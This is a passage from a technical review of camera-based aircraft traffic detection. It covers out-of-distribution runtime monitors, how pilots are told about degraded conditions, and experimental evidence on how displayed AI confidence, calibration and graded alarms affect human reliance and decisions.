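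Checking each property separately can still miss an unusual combination. Low contrast and high brightness, for instance, might each be common in the training images but never occur together. *AutoODD* (2025) argues that systems for avoiding other aircraft may have hidden failures that occur only with particular combinations of weather, light and background.

More complex monitors compare the whole image with the training data. A colour tile of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 numbers, too many to compare directly, so the monitor first reduces them to a short summary. An autoencoder is a network that learns to produce this summary and rebuild the image from it. If the rebuilt image differs a lot from the original, the original is probably unfamiliar. A small difference doesn't show that the image is familiar, because an unfamiliar image can have an ordinary summary. Cima and colleagues want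 developers to work out how often unfamiliar images will get past the monitor.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends monitoring single images and also looking for shifts across many images, which could reveal a slowly clouding lens. It also recommends monitoring the sensors, the flow of data and the network's speed.

An unfamiliar aircraft against a familiar sky is especially hard to catch. If it covers 20 by 10 pixels, it takes up less than 0.1% of a tile and hardly changes the tile's properties. Some methods instead check whether each detected object is familiar, but they can't check objects that the detector missed. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) points out that two standard test scores for these methods, AUROC and FPR95, also leave out missed objects. Suppose ten drones of an unknown type appear, and the detector draws boxes around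 only two of them. A method that correctly flags both boxes as unfamiliar can get a perfect score even though the detector missed eight drones.

### How many errors the monitors miss

A recent test on runway images shows that such monitors are still far from solving the problem. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) combined a small YOLO detector with three monitors. The first checked the aircraft's position and orientation against the permitted approach. The second checked the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges. The third checked whether the network's internal values resembled those recorded for correct detections in training.

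The test used 2,212 synthetic images, each with one runway that the detector hadn't seen in training. An image counted as faulty if the detector missed the runway or gave a false alarm. A box needed an overlap of at least 0.7 to count as correct. The last column follows from the other results.

| Monitors | Images rejected | Faulty images let through, as a share of all images | Share of accepted images that are faulty |
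|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 20.2% |
| Position and orientation | 20.5% | 15.6% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 19.1% | 16.1% | 19.9% |
| Internal values | 10.6% | 16.2% | 18.1% |
| All three | 40.8% | 10.5% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors missed 52% of the faulty images and needlessly rejected 31.1% of all images. The faulty images they missed made up 10.5% of the total. Rejecting the same share of images (40.8%) at random would have raised that only slightly, to 12.0%. This comparison matters because pilots care about errors, but it is a little unfair to the first two monitors, which look for unusual conditions rather than errors. A detector can handle many unusual images correctly. Dario and colleagues themselves consider the availability too low for safety-critical use.

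They also retested the last two monitors on artificially damaged images. In the heaviest simulated fog, 29.3% of images were faulty, and the image-property monitor cut the share that were faulty and let through to 1.2% of all images, but only by rejecting almost everything. Images that it rejected even though the detector had handled them correctly made up 66.6% of the total. With a medium blur like that of frosted glass, 38.6% of images were faulty, and the monitor missed 85% of these, or 32.7% of all images. It rejected 19.4% of the blurred images, about the same as without blur, so it seems not to have detected the damage. Adding the internal monitor reduced the 32.7% to 27.5%.

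These figures come from synthetic images of runways, so a monitor for traffic could do better or worse. Valentin and colleagues don't give a miss rate for their geometric check of the runway corners.

A monitor must in effect find an aircraft itself to recognise that the detector has missed it. Cima and colleagues argue that once a monitor is complex enough to do this, engineers can probably build a more reliable system by improving the detector instead. They also note that even a perfect monitor only reveals failures and does not make them less frequent.

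### What to tell the pilot instead

When a monitor finds that conditions are outside the tested range, the system should stop showing confidences as if they were still valid. The joint report's design already includes a status message about the system's health, which also tells the pilot when the system has suppressed its output below 300 feet. A developer could extend it with two further states:

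- **Degraded:** the display keeps the tracks but removes the confidences, and the pilot knows that the system may miss more aircraft than usual.
- **Unavailable:** the display removes the camera's tracks, and the pilot relies on TCAS and on looking out.

Such a message can help more than any improvement in calibration. When there is a threat, warning the crew changes a failure's rating in the failure table from Hazardous to Minor. The Minor rating assumes that the crew will be ready to find the traffic by eye, so the message has to be rare enough for pilots to take it seriously. If the status were "unavailable" for every image that the three runway monitors rejected, that would be two images in five. Waiting until a problem has lasted five seconds would remove many of these warnings, but an aircraft closing at 100 metres per second would come 500 metres nearer in that time.

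Conditions often differ across the view, so a warning could also apply to only part of it. *Model-Agnostic Uncertainty-Aware Semantic Segmentation with Conformal Risk Guarantees for Scene Understanding* tests such a rule on street scenes. The system labels each pixel with a category and rejects the label if its uncertainty exceeds a limit. Engineers use labelled images to choose the limits so that the error rate among accepted pixels stays below a target. This guarantee assumes that new images resemble those used to set the limits, and the rule became less effective on a different collection of images.

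For traffic detection, brightness and contrast in each part of the image may be a simpler basis for warning the pilot, because they can be measured without the network. If low sun blinded the camera across 30 degrees of its 220-degree field of view, the display could hatch that sector to show the pilot that a lack of symbols there doesn't mean there is no traffic.

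## What pilots and operators do when they see a system's confidence

A low confidence or a hatched sector makes a flight safer only if the pilot behaves differently because of it, for example by looking out sooner. Most experiments on this behaviour used alarms, radar images or advice about ice and weather instead of a camera-based traffic detector. They are still relevant to the fourth step of the argument, that people rely more on a system when it displays higher confidence.

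### Trust, reliance and compliance

Trust is a belief and reliance is behaviour, so one can change without the other. A pilot who distrusts a traffic display may still turn when it shows an aircraft ahead, because there is no time to check. Another pilot may trust the display completely and still look outside because the airline's procedure requires it. Researchers measure trust with questionnaires and reliance by recording what people do.

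Relying on a warning system involves both compliance, which means responding when the system raises an alarm, and reliance on silence, which means getting on with other work when it doesn't. False alarms should mainly reduce compliance, because the pilot learns that markers are often wrong. Misses should mainly reduce reliance on silence, but only if the pilot finds out about them. A pilot can easily get both wrong at once by dismissing markers as clutter and treating an empty display as proof that nothing is there.

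Over-reliance means relying on a wrong output, such as turning away from a cloud that the detector has marked as an aircraft. Under-reliance means not relying on a correct output. In *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, Sadler, Battiste and colleagues call these misuse and disuse. They attribute misuse to trust that exceeds the system's capability, and disuse to trust that falls short of it. In an extreme case of disuse, people switch the system off. *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff* cites a 1989 paper suggesting that people regularly disabled warning systems in locomotives, aircraft and process plants.

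Appropriate reliance avoids both errors, but a pilot can't fully achieve it with a confidence alone. Suppose a display shows 100 detections with a calibrated confidence of 0.8, and the pilot can't check any of them. A pilot who acts on all of them over-relies on about 20 false detections, and one who ignores them all under-relies on about 80 correct ones. The confidence still helps, because the pilot can treat these detections differently from ones at 0.3. An experiment therefore has to count how many of each error people make, as well as show that they follow the confidence.

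The right amount of trust also changes during a flight. Okamura and Yamada's *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment* describes over-trust and under-trust as common when conditions change. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) argues that people have to keep readjusting their trust as a system's performance fluctuates. A pilot who has learned to trust a detector in clear air will trust it too much in haze unless something on the display prompts the pilot to adjust.

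### Wrong advice about ice

The most relevant experiments with pilots concern ice, which can make either the wing or the tail stall. Pilots are taught to lower the nose if the wing stalls and to raise it if the tail stalls, so a pilot who misdiagnoses the stall may do the opposite of what is needed.

*Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) describes a study in which 27 commercial pilots each flew 20 instrument approaches in a moving simulator. Eight approaches involved ice on the wing, eight involved ice on the tail, and four had no ice. One group flew without an aid. A second group had a status display that showed where the ice was, and a third had a command display that recommended what to do. The displays' information was right 70% of the time.

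Without an aid, 30% of the encounters ended in a stall. The figure fell to 18% when the aid gave pilots an accurate diagnosis and rose to 89% when the diagnosis was wrong.

If these rates applied to every encounter, pilots using an aid that was right 70% of the time would stall in about 39% of them (0.7 × 18% + 0.3 × 89%), which is worse than having no aid. The aid would have to be right about 83% of the time just to match the stall rate without one. This calculation is rough because Bragg and colleagues give the stall rates as one example of their results. But it shows how an aid that is usually right can still do harm if people follow it when it is wrong and the wrong response is dangerous.

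Both kinds of display had this problem. An instruction to turn left is a command display, and a marker for another aircraft is a status display. Bragg and colleagues suggest that a command display may be better when the pilot has to act immediately. They suggest a status display may be better when there is more time or a wrong action would be very serious, because it led to fewer errors than the command display when the information was inaccurate. This is a reason to show a doubtful detection as a marker and let the pilot choose the manoeuvre.

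### McGuirl and Sarter's icing experiment

Bragg and colleagues planned to look next for ways to keep pilots from relying too much on the icing aid, and their cockpit display design already included a continually updated reliability reading. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested the idea with a neural-network aid that helped pilots detect and handle ice. Thirty instructor pilots, in two groups of 15, each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. One group knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other saw a continually updated display of the system's confidence in its ability to do its task.

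The group with the updated confidence did better in three ways:

- They had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice.
- They were more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when it didn't produce the desired result.
- Their estimates of the system's accuracy were closer to the truth.

This is the best evidence that a displayed confidence can help in a cockpit, because the participants were experienced pilots who were flying at the time and stalls are a direct measure of safety. The explanation is also plausible. Suppose an aid is right 90% of the time in half of its cases and 50% in the other half. A pilot who knows only that it is right 70% of the time overall has to treat all cases alike. A pilot who sees the updated confidence can follow the advice in the first half and be ready to do something else in the second.

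The reversals fit this explanation, because a pilot who knows a diagnosis is doubtful has a reason to abandon it early. Pilots' better estimates of the aid's accuracy are weaker evidence, since a pilot can know the average accuracy exactly and still follow the aid when it is wrong.

McGuirl and Sarter suggest that their findings can inform decision aids in many fast-moving fields, but pilots may find it harder to recognize a wrong response with a traffic detector than with their icing aid. A pilot who responds wrongly to ice can notice that the aircraft is still handling badly and try the opposite. After turning away from a falsely detected aircraft, a pilot sees empty sky ahead, just as they would if the aircraft had been real. Pilots may therefore be unable to correct mistakes with traffic by reversing their response, which seems to have helped in the icing study.

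The icing aid also dealt with a single problem at a time, in the pilot's own aircraft. A traffic display can show five tracks, each with its own confidence, and the pilot may have a second or two to compare them. If an icing aid misses ice, the aircraft's handling may still alert the pilot, but an undetected glider has no effect on the aircraft until it is too late to avoid a collision.

The comparison was between two kinds of information about reliability, so it can't show how either group would have done without any. It also can't show how pilots respond to badly calibrated confidences.

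### Alarms with two grades

A traffic display with two or three confidence levels works much like a graded alarm, also called a likelihood alarm, whose colour or wording shows how likely it is to be true. In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested such alarms on people who did a tracking task while watching four numbers for signs of a signal. The researchers concluded that graded alarms can improve how people divide their attention between tasks without necessarily demanding more of it.

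Bustamante and Bliss (2005) measured the benefit in *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals*. Thirty students did a tracking task and a resource-management task on one screen while alarms about two engines appeared on another. They could ignore an alarm or press a key to see the engines' oil temperature and pressure. A pilot makes a similar choice when deciding whether to look out of the window for a reported aircraft.

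Each 30-minute session had 100 alarms, of which 18 were true. In one session, all the alarms looked and sounded the same. In the other, they came in two grades. Fourteen of the 16 high-grade alarms were true (88%), compared with 4 of the 84 low-grade alarms (5%). Participants knew these percentages in advance.

| | One kind of alarm | Two grades |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms checked | 56% | 80% |
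| False alarms checked | 54% | 27% |
| All alarms checked | 54% | 37% |

With two grades, participants found about four more engine faults per session and made about 18 fewer checks. The effects were large. Partial eta squared, a measure of effect size that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.51 for true alarms and 0.67 for false ones, and 0.14 is usually considered large. The number of true alarms checked rose more when the workload was high, which is encouraging for a busy cockpit.

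However, the grades had a drawback. Participants couldn't distinguish true alarms from false ones of the same grade until they checked, so the averages imply that they checked about 96% of the high-grade alarms and 25% of the low-grade ones. At that rate, they would have ignored about three of the four real faults that had a low-grade alarm.

Ignoring low-grade alarms was sensible under the scoring rules, which made checking worthwhile only when an alarm had more than a one-in-seven chance of being true. By the same rules, participants should have checked every alarm when there was only one kind, since 18% were true, but they checked about half. Part of the improvement therefore came from correcting under-reliance. (The rules leave out the time that each check took from the other tasks.)

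### More grades and no way to check

Results are less favourable when people can't check the alerts. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, had 44 students supervise a simulated chemical plant. An automatic system tested 100 containers and gave an alert for 68. Participants had five seconds to decide whether to repair a container, with no further information, while also calculating orders for chemicals. One group had a single kind of alert, another had two grades and the third had three. Before the task, they had all practised with feedback and then learned how often each kind of alert was true.

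| Alert | Chance that it is true | Alerts answered with a repair |
|---|---|---|
| Single kind | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| Two grades: red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| Two grades: yellow | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| Three grades: red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| Three grades: amber | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| Three grades: yellow | 18% | 1 of 34 |

Participants followed the stated probabilities closely. They made significantly fewer wrong decisions with two grades than with one, and fewer still with three, because they made fewer needless repairs. Wiczorek and colleagues found no significant difference in missed faults, the more dangerous error, or in performance on the ordering task. In an earlier experiment with the same setup, which they summarise, a two-grade system did improve performance on the ordering task, so the evidence on workload is mixed.

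Based on the table, about 29 of the 68 alerts were true, and participants would have missed about 13 of these faults with one kind of alert, 12 with two grades and 9 with three. The drop to 9 could be a real improvement that groups of about 15 people were too small to confirm, but even with three grades, participants would have missed almost a third of the faults the system reported.

Participants lost the same number of points for a needless repair as for a missed fault, so the best strategy was to repair only when an alert was more likely true than false. Anyone who followed it perfectly would have made about 17 errors with either two or three grades. The third grade didn't make better decisions possible, but it seems to have helped participants recognise the alerts that were best ignored. They still answered almost a quarter of the yellow alerts when 29% were true, and almost none when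 18% were. Wiczorek and colleagues suspect that people reduced the three grades to two, in which case a single kind of alert with a higher threshold might have worked as well.

The students in this experiment responded to yellow alerts, at 18%, almost as if there had been no alert. A pilot with the same habit would be in danger, because by the earlier cost rule a detection with an 18% chance of being an aircraft is well worth a look. If a traffic display uses a "low" level, training has to make clear that it means "look when you can" rather than "probably nothing".

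The two experiments differ on missed faults partly because their alarm systems differed in how well they separated real faults from false alarms. In Bustamante and Bliss's system, the top grade contained 14 of the 18 real faults, so people could ignore nearly everything else and still find most of them. In the chemical plant, the top grade contained only about 14 of 29. Graded confidences will help a pilot find more aircraft only if the detector gives most real aircraft a high confidence, which calibration doesn't guarantee.

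In both experiments the top grade was also shown in red, and Bustamante and Bliss added the word "DANGER" and a higher-pitched sound. People may have responded partly to these signs of urgency, although Bustamante and Bliss cite earlier work in which an alarm's reliability mattered more. If a designer keeps red for urgent alerts, as the cockpit rules require, people may respond less strongly to confidence levels than they did in these experiments.

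### Finding targets in a radar image

Spain and Bliss, in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, used a task closer to object detection. Forty-one students looked for a hidden enemy target in simulated radar images. Each image contained ten shapes and disappeared after one second. A detection aid then showed its confidence that a target was present, as a number and a coloured bar, and the participant answered yes or no. The aid's confidence was 75%, 50% or 25%, and the same percentage of the images given each confidence contained a target, so the confidences were calibrated. Some trials had no aid.

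The table gives the results for clear images. The last column follows from the others.

| Aid's confidence | Images reported to have a target | Empty images reported to have a target | Answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 77% | 63% | 70% |
| 50% | 52% | 40% | 62% |
| 25% | 34% | 26% | 70% |

Participants' answers closely followed the aid's confidence, with a partial eta squared of 0.70. False alarms also rose with the aid's confidence. Participants reported a target in 36% of the empty images without the aid, and in 63% when the aid's confidence was 75%. Spain and Bliss regard this as a drawback and compare it to automation bias, in which people substitute a system's output for their own judgment.

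Some of this increase is expected when people use a calibrated confidence well. If three images in four contain a target, an ambiguous shape is more likely to be one, so it makes sense to say yes more readily. Participants could have scored better by relying on the aid completely. If they had answered yes to every image at 75% and no to every image at 25%, they would have been right 75% of the time, compared with about 70% when they combined the confidence with what they had seen. By this measure they under-relied on the aid, even though their false alarms looked like over-reliance.

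This result shows that adding a quick look to a good confidence can make a decision worse if the person gives the look too much weight. It doesn't mean a pilot should stop looking. The students had one second to look at ten shapes, while a pilot may be able to look several times, and the view from the window gets better as the aircraft approaches.

Spain and Bliss also told half of the participants that the aid was an advanced system and the other half that it was obsolete. The description made no significant difference with clear images. With poor images and a confidence of 75%, people reported a target 85% of the time with the "advanced" aid and 74% with the "obsolete" one, although the two were equally accurate. At a confidence of 50%, the figures were 66% and 53%. A pilot flying in haze might likewise rely more on a detector because of how its manufacturer describes it, even if the displayed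 confidence is the same.

The combat identification experiments by Finger and Bisantz and by Riveiro and colleagues, described earlier, provide little evidence about whether a displayed confidence helps people decide if anything is there, because the contact was already on the screen.

### Probabilities beside the source data

A pilot using a traffic display can often check a detection against the enlarged picture or the view outside. In two studies, people were given a probability together with the data it was based on.

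In *Effects of Probabilistic Flight-Route Risk Estimates for Enhanced Decisions (FRREED)*, Parmar (2020) asked 324 students and 21 pilots to judge from weather radar images whether a flight route was safe. Some also saw the probability that the route would come within 20 nautical miles of hazardous weather in the next 45 minutes, and they made better decisions than those who saw only the radar image. This result is mainly about students, because the 21 pilots were spread over four groups and only two of them were in the group without the probability.

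Sadler and colleagues studied 12 airline pilots who worked as ground operators. In each of six scenarios, a pilot had to divert six aircraft under time pressure. An automated planner recommended an airport and runway for each aircraft. In some scenarios it also gave the probability of landing successfully on the first attempt, such as 55%, and in others it added the reasons. The pilots could always look up the weather reports and airport charts that the planner had used.

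The best available option had a high probability of success (0.8 to 1.0) for half the aircraft and a low one (0.4 to 0.65) for the rest. The last two columns combine the scenarios with and without reasons, which had similar results.

| | No probability shown | High probability of success shown | Low probability of success shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot checked the source data | 62–65% | 28–34% | 41–44% |
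| Pilot looked at other options | 73–74% | 37–38% | 76–78% |

When the planner displayed a high probability, the pilots checked the data about half as often and looked at fewer alternatives, which is a reasonable way to save time for harder cases. When it displayed a low probability, they looked for alternatives as often as before but still checked the data less. They seem to have accepted the number and concentrated on finding a better airport.

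A pilot who sees a traffic detection with a confidence of 0.5 might likewise accept the number without checking whether it is right. The comparison isn't exact, because the planner's probability described how a landing would turn out, not how likely its recommendation was to be correct. The study also can't show whether checking less did any harm, since the planner always recommended the option it calculated to be best.

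The pilots also reported significantly more trust when the planner showed more information. Sadler and colleagues write in their summary that agreement with the recommendations increased too, but the effect was not significant in their statistical test. Agreement was high throughout, at 73% to 95%. Because trust and checking changed while final decisions hardly did, a questionnaire about trust is a poor substitute for measuring behaviour.

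### How the studies compare with a cockpit

The studies differ in who took part, how busy they were, and whether they could check the system's output.

| Study | Participants | Time pressure and workload | Could they check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bragg and colleagues | 27 commercial pilots | Flying an approach | Partly, from how the aircraft handled |
| McGuirl and Sarter | 30 instructor pilots | Flying an approach | Partly, from how the aircraft handled |
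| Sadler and colleagues | 12 airline pilots | Six aircraft to divert, under time pressure | Yes, by opening reports and charts |
| Bustamante and Bliss | 30 students | Two other tasks, at low and high workload | Yes, by pressing a key |
| Wiczorek and colleagues | 44 students | Five seconds per decision and one other task | No |
| Spain and Bliss | 41 students | One-second view of each image | Only from memory |
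| Parmar | 324 students and 21 pilots | No other task | Yes, the radar image was on the screen |

In every study that displayed a confidence or a likelihood, it affected what people did. This held for pilots and students, at high and low workload, and with both numbers and colours. The part of the argument's fourth step that says people respond to a marker is therefore fairly well supported. It is much less certain that they respond by the right amount.

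Expertise doesn't seem to protect people from following wrong advice. The pilots in the first icing study stalled far more often when given a wrong diagnosis than when given none, and the airline pilots in the diversion study didn't verify every recommendation. But no experiment described here gave students and experts the same task in comparable numbers, so the effect of expertise is unclear.

Whether people can check an alarm may matter more. In Bustamante and Bliss's experiment, people could check easily, and grades helped them check the right alarms and find more real faults. Grades mostly reduced needless actions in the chemical plant, where people couldn't check. A pilot's situation lies between the two, because looking out is quick but a distant aircraft may be too small to recognise.

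Pilots are used to making their own visual checks. In a survey by Bragg and colleagues, 93% of the 386 regional airline pilots who replied said they detect ice mainly by looking for it, even though they can't see the tail from the cockpit. That habit would help with a traffic display, as long as the display doesn't weaken it.

### Whether people become less vigilant

The diversion study gives the most direct evidence that displaying a probability can make people check less themselves. It was a small study of ground operators, but the participants were experienced pilots, and the drop in checking was large and statistically significant. The first icing study, in which wrong diagnoses misled pilots, is consistent with this.

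Both cases involve checking something the system has reported. The joint report's assumption that crews stay alert mainly concerns what they do when the display is empty, and the alarm experiments provide almost no evidence about that. Bustamante and Bliss's alarm system detected every engine fault, so silence always meant there was no fault. Spain and Bliss's aid never missed a target either, and the chemical plant's system missed about 1 fault in 30. Participants therefore had little or no reason to keep watch on their own, whereas a pilot whose traffic detector misses one aircraft in five has good reason to.

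Pilots who look outside less because they have a traffic display can still miss fewer aircraft overall. In an invented example, a pilot without a display fails to spot 30% of nearby aircraft in time. The pilot then gets a display whose detector misses 20%. If the pilot avoids every aircraft displayed and still misses only 30% of the others, 6% go unnoticed (0.2 × 0.3). If the pilot looks out less and misses 65% of the others, 13% go unnoticed (0.2 × 0.65), which is more than double but still far below 30%.

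If the detector misses 60% of aircraft, as in the earlier example of haze, the less attentive pilot fails to notice 39% and would be safer without the display. The calculation also assumes that the pilot and the camera miss different aircraft. But a small grey aircraft against grey cloud is hard for both to see, so the real figures are probably worse.

Researchers could test whether showing confidences affects how well pilots find aircraft the system has missed. They could leave some aircraft off a simulated traffic display and record how often pilots find them, with and without confidences beside the aircraft that are shown. Eye tracking would show whether pilots also spend less time looking outside. High confidences could make pilots look outside less because the system seems dependable, while low ones could remind them that it makes mistakes. The test would need long stretches with few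 or no errors, because pilots are most likely to stop looking then.

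## Whether an accurate confidence leads to better decisions

Pilots and students act differently when a display shows a confidence, so a wrong confidence could mislead them. To measure how much calibration matters, researchers have to keep the system's answers the same and change only the confidences, rather than compare a display that has confidences with one that has none. Neither McGuirl and Sarter's icing experiment nor the alarm experiments changed only the confidences. The experiments that did were outside aviation, and their participants were members of the public recruited online.

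### The same answers with different confidences

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 126 people whether photos showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants gave a first answer, saw an AI's answer with its confidence, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in all three groups of 42, but its average confidence was 60% in one group, 70% in another and 80% in the third. Participants practised on ten photos and then did 30 more, without learning which answers were right.

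Most people did not notice when the confidences were wrong. Only 12 of the 42 people with the underconfident AI recognised that it was underconfident, and only 11 of the 42 with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident. The three groups reported similar trust in the AI. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues repeated the test with 126 new people, but told them whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and gave them feedback during practice.

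| AI's average confidence | Advice adopted, not told | Advice adopted, told | Gain in accuracy, not told | Gain in accuracy, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 40% | 45% | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |
| 70% (matches accuracy) | 57% | 59% | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 70% | 46% | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

Without the warning, an overconfident AI led people to follow more wrong advice, and an underconfident one led them to reject more correct advice. Over 30 photos, the AI's help added 3.6 correct answers when its average confidence was right, but only about 2 when it was too high or too low.

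The warning raised the share of people who recognised the miscalibration to about three-quarters, but it didn't significantly improve their accuracy. People with the overconfident AI followed wrong advice less often but rejected correct advice more often. They trusted the AI's answers less, even though the answers were as accurate as before. The warning's wording may have contributed to this, because its example was an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one.

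If a traffic display warned that its confidences might be too high, pilots could similarly start to doubt detections of real aircraft. Removing the confidences in such conditions may be safer, as in the "degraded" state suggested earlier. Li and colleagues mention this option but point out that people then lose the benefits of seeing the confidence.

In their experiment, Li and colleagues called the AI calibrated if its average confidence matched its overall accuracy, a much looser definition than the one used for detectors. An AI that gave 85% to every wrong answer and about 64% to every right one would also count as calibrated. The results therefore show that the general level of the confidences affects decisions, but not what people gain when each confidence is accurate.

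### Adjusting the number for the reader

Even a perfectly calibrated number may mislead if people don't take it at face value. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe choices under risk, holds that people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. A common formula for this is

w(p) = p^γ ÷ (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Here p is the stated probability, w(p) is the probability that people act on, and γ sets the amount of distortion, with none at γ = 1. At γ = 0.71, a value estimated for people in the United States, people treat a stated 90% as if it were 79% and a stated 5% as if it were 11%. A designer could therefore display a more extreme probability so that people act on the right one.

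Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, tested this idea with a neural network's predictions. In one task, 150 people saw the chance of rain and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people played loan officers and saw the chance that a borrower would repay. Each person saw 20 cases from one of five versions:

- the network's original probabilities
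- probabilities calibrated by isotonic regression
- the original probabilities with the prospect-theory adjustment
- calibrated probabilities with the same adjustment
- a control in which the outcomes were random and had nothing to do with the predictions.

Calibration reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.089 to 0.008 in the rain task and from 0.064 to 0.006 in the loan task, but it hardly changed how closely people's actions followed the predictions. Applying the adjustment to the calibrated probabilities significantly strengthened the correlation between predictions and actions in both tasks. People reported about the same level of trust in every version except the random one.

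This is weaker evidence than it seems, because correlation is a poor way to detect the benefits of calibration. Suppose a forecast overstates every chance of rain by 20 percentage points. People may cancel far too many picnics, but they still cancel more often when the forecast chance of rain is higher, so the correlation can stay the same. Nizri and colleagues measured trust and correlation, and neither shows whether people made better decisions.

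Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, did measure accuracy. Their participants dated paintings, recognised cities, spotted sarcasm and guessed people's incomes, always choosing between two answers. The advice was the average answer of earlier participants, presented as an AI's, and its confidences were roughly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.074. They then worked out how to change those confidences:

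1. They collected several thousand answers from people before and after they saw the advice. People changed their response about half the time.
2. They trained one network to predict whether a person would respond to the advice and another to predict by how much.
3. They used these networks to find the change in displayed confidence that should produce the best final answers. The result overstated the confidence but left the recommended answer alone.
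4. They tested the overstated confidences on new participants.

British participants' accuracy after advice improved by 8.5 percentage points more for paintings, and 1.7 points more for cities, with the overstated confidences than with the original ones. The improvement was also significant for British and American participants combined.

This looks like the opposite of what Li and colleagues found, but the difference probably comes from how good the advice was. In the painting task, the advice was right 90% of the time and people alone were right 64% of the time. If their errors were independent, the advice would be right in about 84% of disagreements, so almost anything that makes people follow it more often will help. In Li and colleagues' task, the AI was right 70% of the time and people alone about 65%. With three possible answers and the same assumption about errors, the AI would be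 right in only about half of disagreements. In that case people need to know which advice to follow, and overstated confidence makes that harder.

A traffic detector's advantage over the pilot changes with distance. The detector may be much better than the eye at three kilometres and much worse at 300 metres, so no single overstatement of its confidence would suit both distances.

### The cost of an altered number

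An altered confidence is no longer valid for the tracker or the safety case. Solving the prospect-theory formula exactly would turn a calibrated 90% into a displayed 97%. Nizri and colleagues' approximation turns it into 99.8%, which raises the odds from 9:1 to about 560:1. With even prior odds, a tracker combining two such independent detections would calculate odds of over 300,000:1 instead of the correct 81:1. A safety analyst would expect about one in 560 of these detections to be false, when the actual rate is one in ten.

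A developer could avoid this by using the calibrated confidence inside the system and altering only the displayed number. But the recordings would then need both numbers, and an instructor would have to explain to crews why one in ten markers labelled 99.8% is false. EASA also expects valid explanations from Level 1B upwards, and it would be hard to argue that such a number is one.

The adjustment can also backfire with trained readers. The same approximation turns a calibrated 5% into 1.6%, assuming people will treat 1.6% as if it were 5%. A crew required to look out for anything above 4% would take the number literally and ignore the detection. Pilots who learned from experience what the altered numbers mean would correct for them, and the adjustment would then distort their decisions. Vodrahalli and colleagues didn't study how people adapt over time. They acknowledge that their altered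 confidences can mislead users and don't consider the method ready for practical use.

A designer can get much of the same benefit without displaying a false number. If tests show that pilots respond too weakly to detections at 0.3, the display can mark those detections with a symbol that means "look". The designer then sets the boundary between symbols based on the harm from each kind of mistake and how pilots respond, while the underlying probability stays calibrated.

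### What the pilot already knows

The other argument against making calibration the goal is that a confidence helps only if it adds to what the person already knows. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) had 72 people predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year from details such as age and occupation. Participants made their own prediction, then chose between it and an AI's. Half of them saw a confidence, worded as how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people. Zhang and colleagues checked that these confidences were well calibrated, but they didn't test miscalibrated ones.

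Seeing the confidences made people's reliance on the AI more appropriate. Participants who saw them chose the AI's prediction more often when its confidence was above 80%, while those who didn't relied on it about equally at every level. But final accuracy didn't improve significantly. The AI was right 75% of the time and people 65%, and people were less accurate at every level of confidence. Their own answer was usually no better when the AI's confidence was low and they were right to doubt it, and most of them already agreed with the AI when its confidence was high.

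All participants saw the person's marital status, but half of them worked with an AI that they knew had been trained without it. This made no significant difference, so knowing something the AI doesn't isn't always enough. A pilot may have more useful information, such as a glider's radio call, and can look again as the other aircraft gets closer. A confidence should be more helpful in those cases than in the income task.

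A pilot's own observations can reverse which of two calibrated detections is more likely to be real. In an invented example, detections at 0.8 confidence come from large, clear shapes, and those at 0.6 come from faint, distant ones. The pilot looks for each and spots 95% of the real aircraft at 0.8 but only 20% of those at 0.6, and never mistakes a false alarm for an aircraft. If the pilot sees nothing, a detection at 0.8 has about a 17% chance of being real, while one at 0.6 has about a 55% chance.

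| Confidence | Detections | Real | Pilot sees nothing | Of these, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1,000 | 800 | 240 | 40 (17%) |
| 0.6 | 1,000 | 600 | 880 | 480 (55%) |

Both confidences are perfectly calibrated, but once the pilot has looked and seen nothing, the detection at 0.6 is more than three times as likely to be an aircraft as the one at 0.8. A pilot who dismissed the 0.6 detection and kept searching for the 0.8 one would be pursuing the one less likely to be an aircraft.

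Human-aligned calibration is meant to prevent this. Roughly, it requires that when the system and the person are both more confident, the object is at least as likely to be real. To test for it, engineers would have to record pilots' own impressions of many detections, and the result might not hold for a pilot with better eyesight.

Ordinary calibration is still the right goal when the pilot is deciding whether to look out, because they haven't yet gathered any evidence of their own. After looking, the pilot also needs to know whether the aircraft should have been visible. Showing the distance beside the confidence would help, and it's much easier than calibrating for each pilot.

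### From online participants to crews

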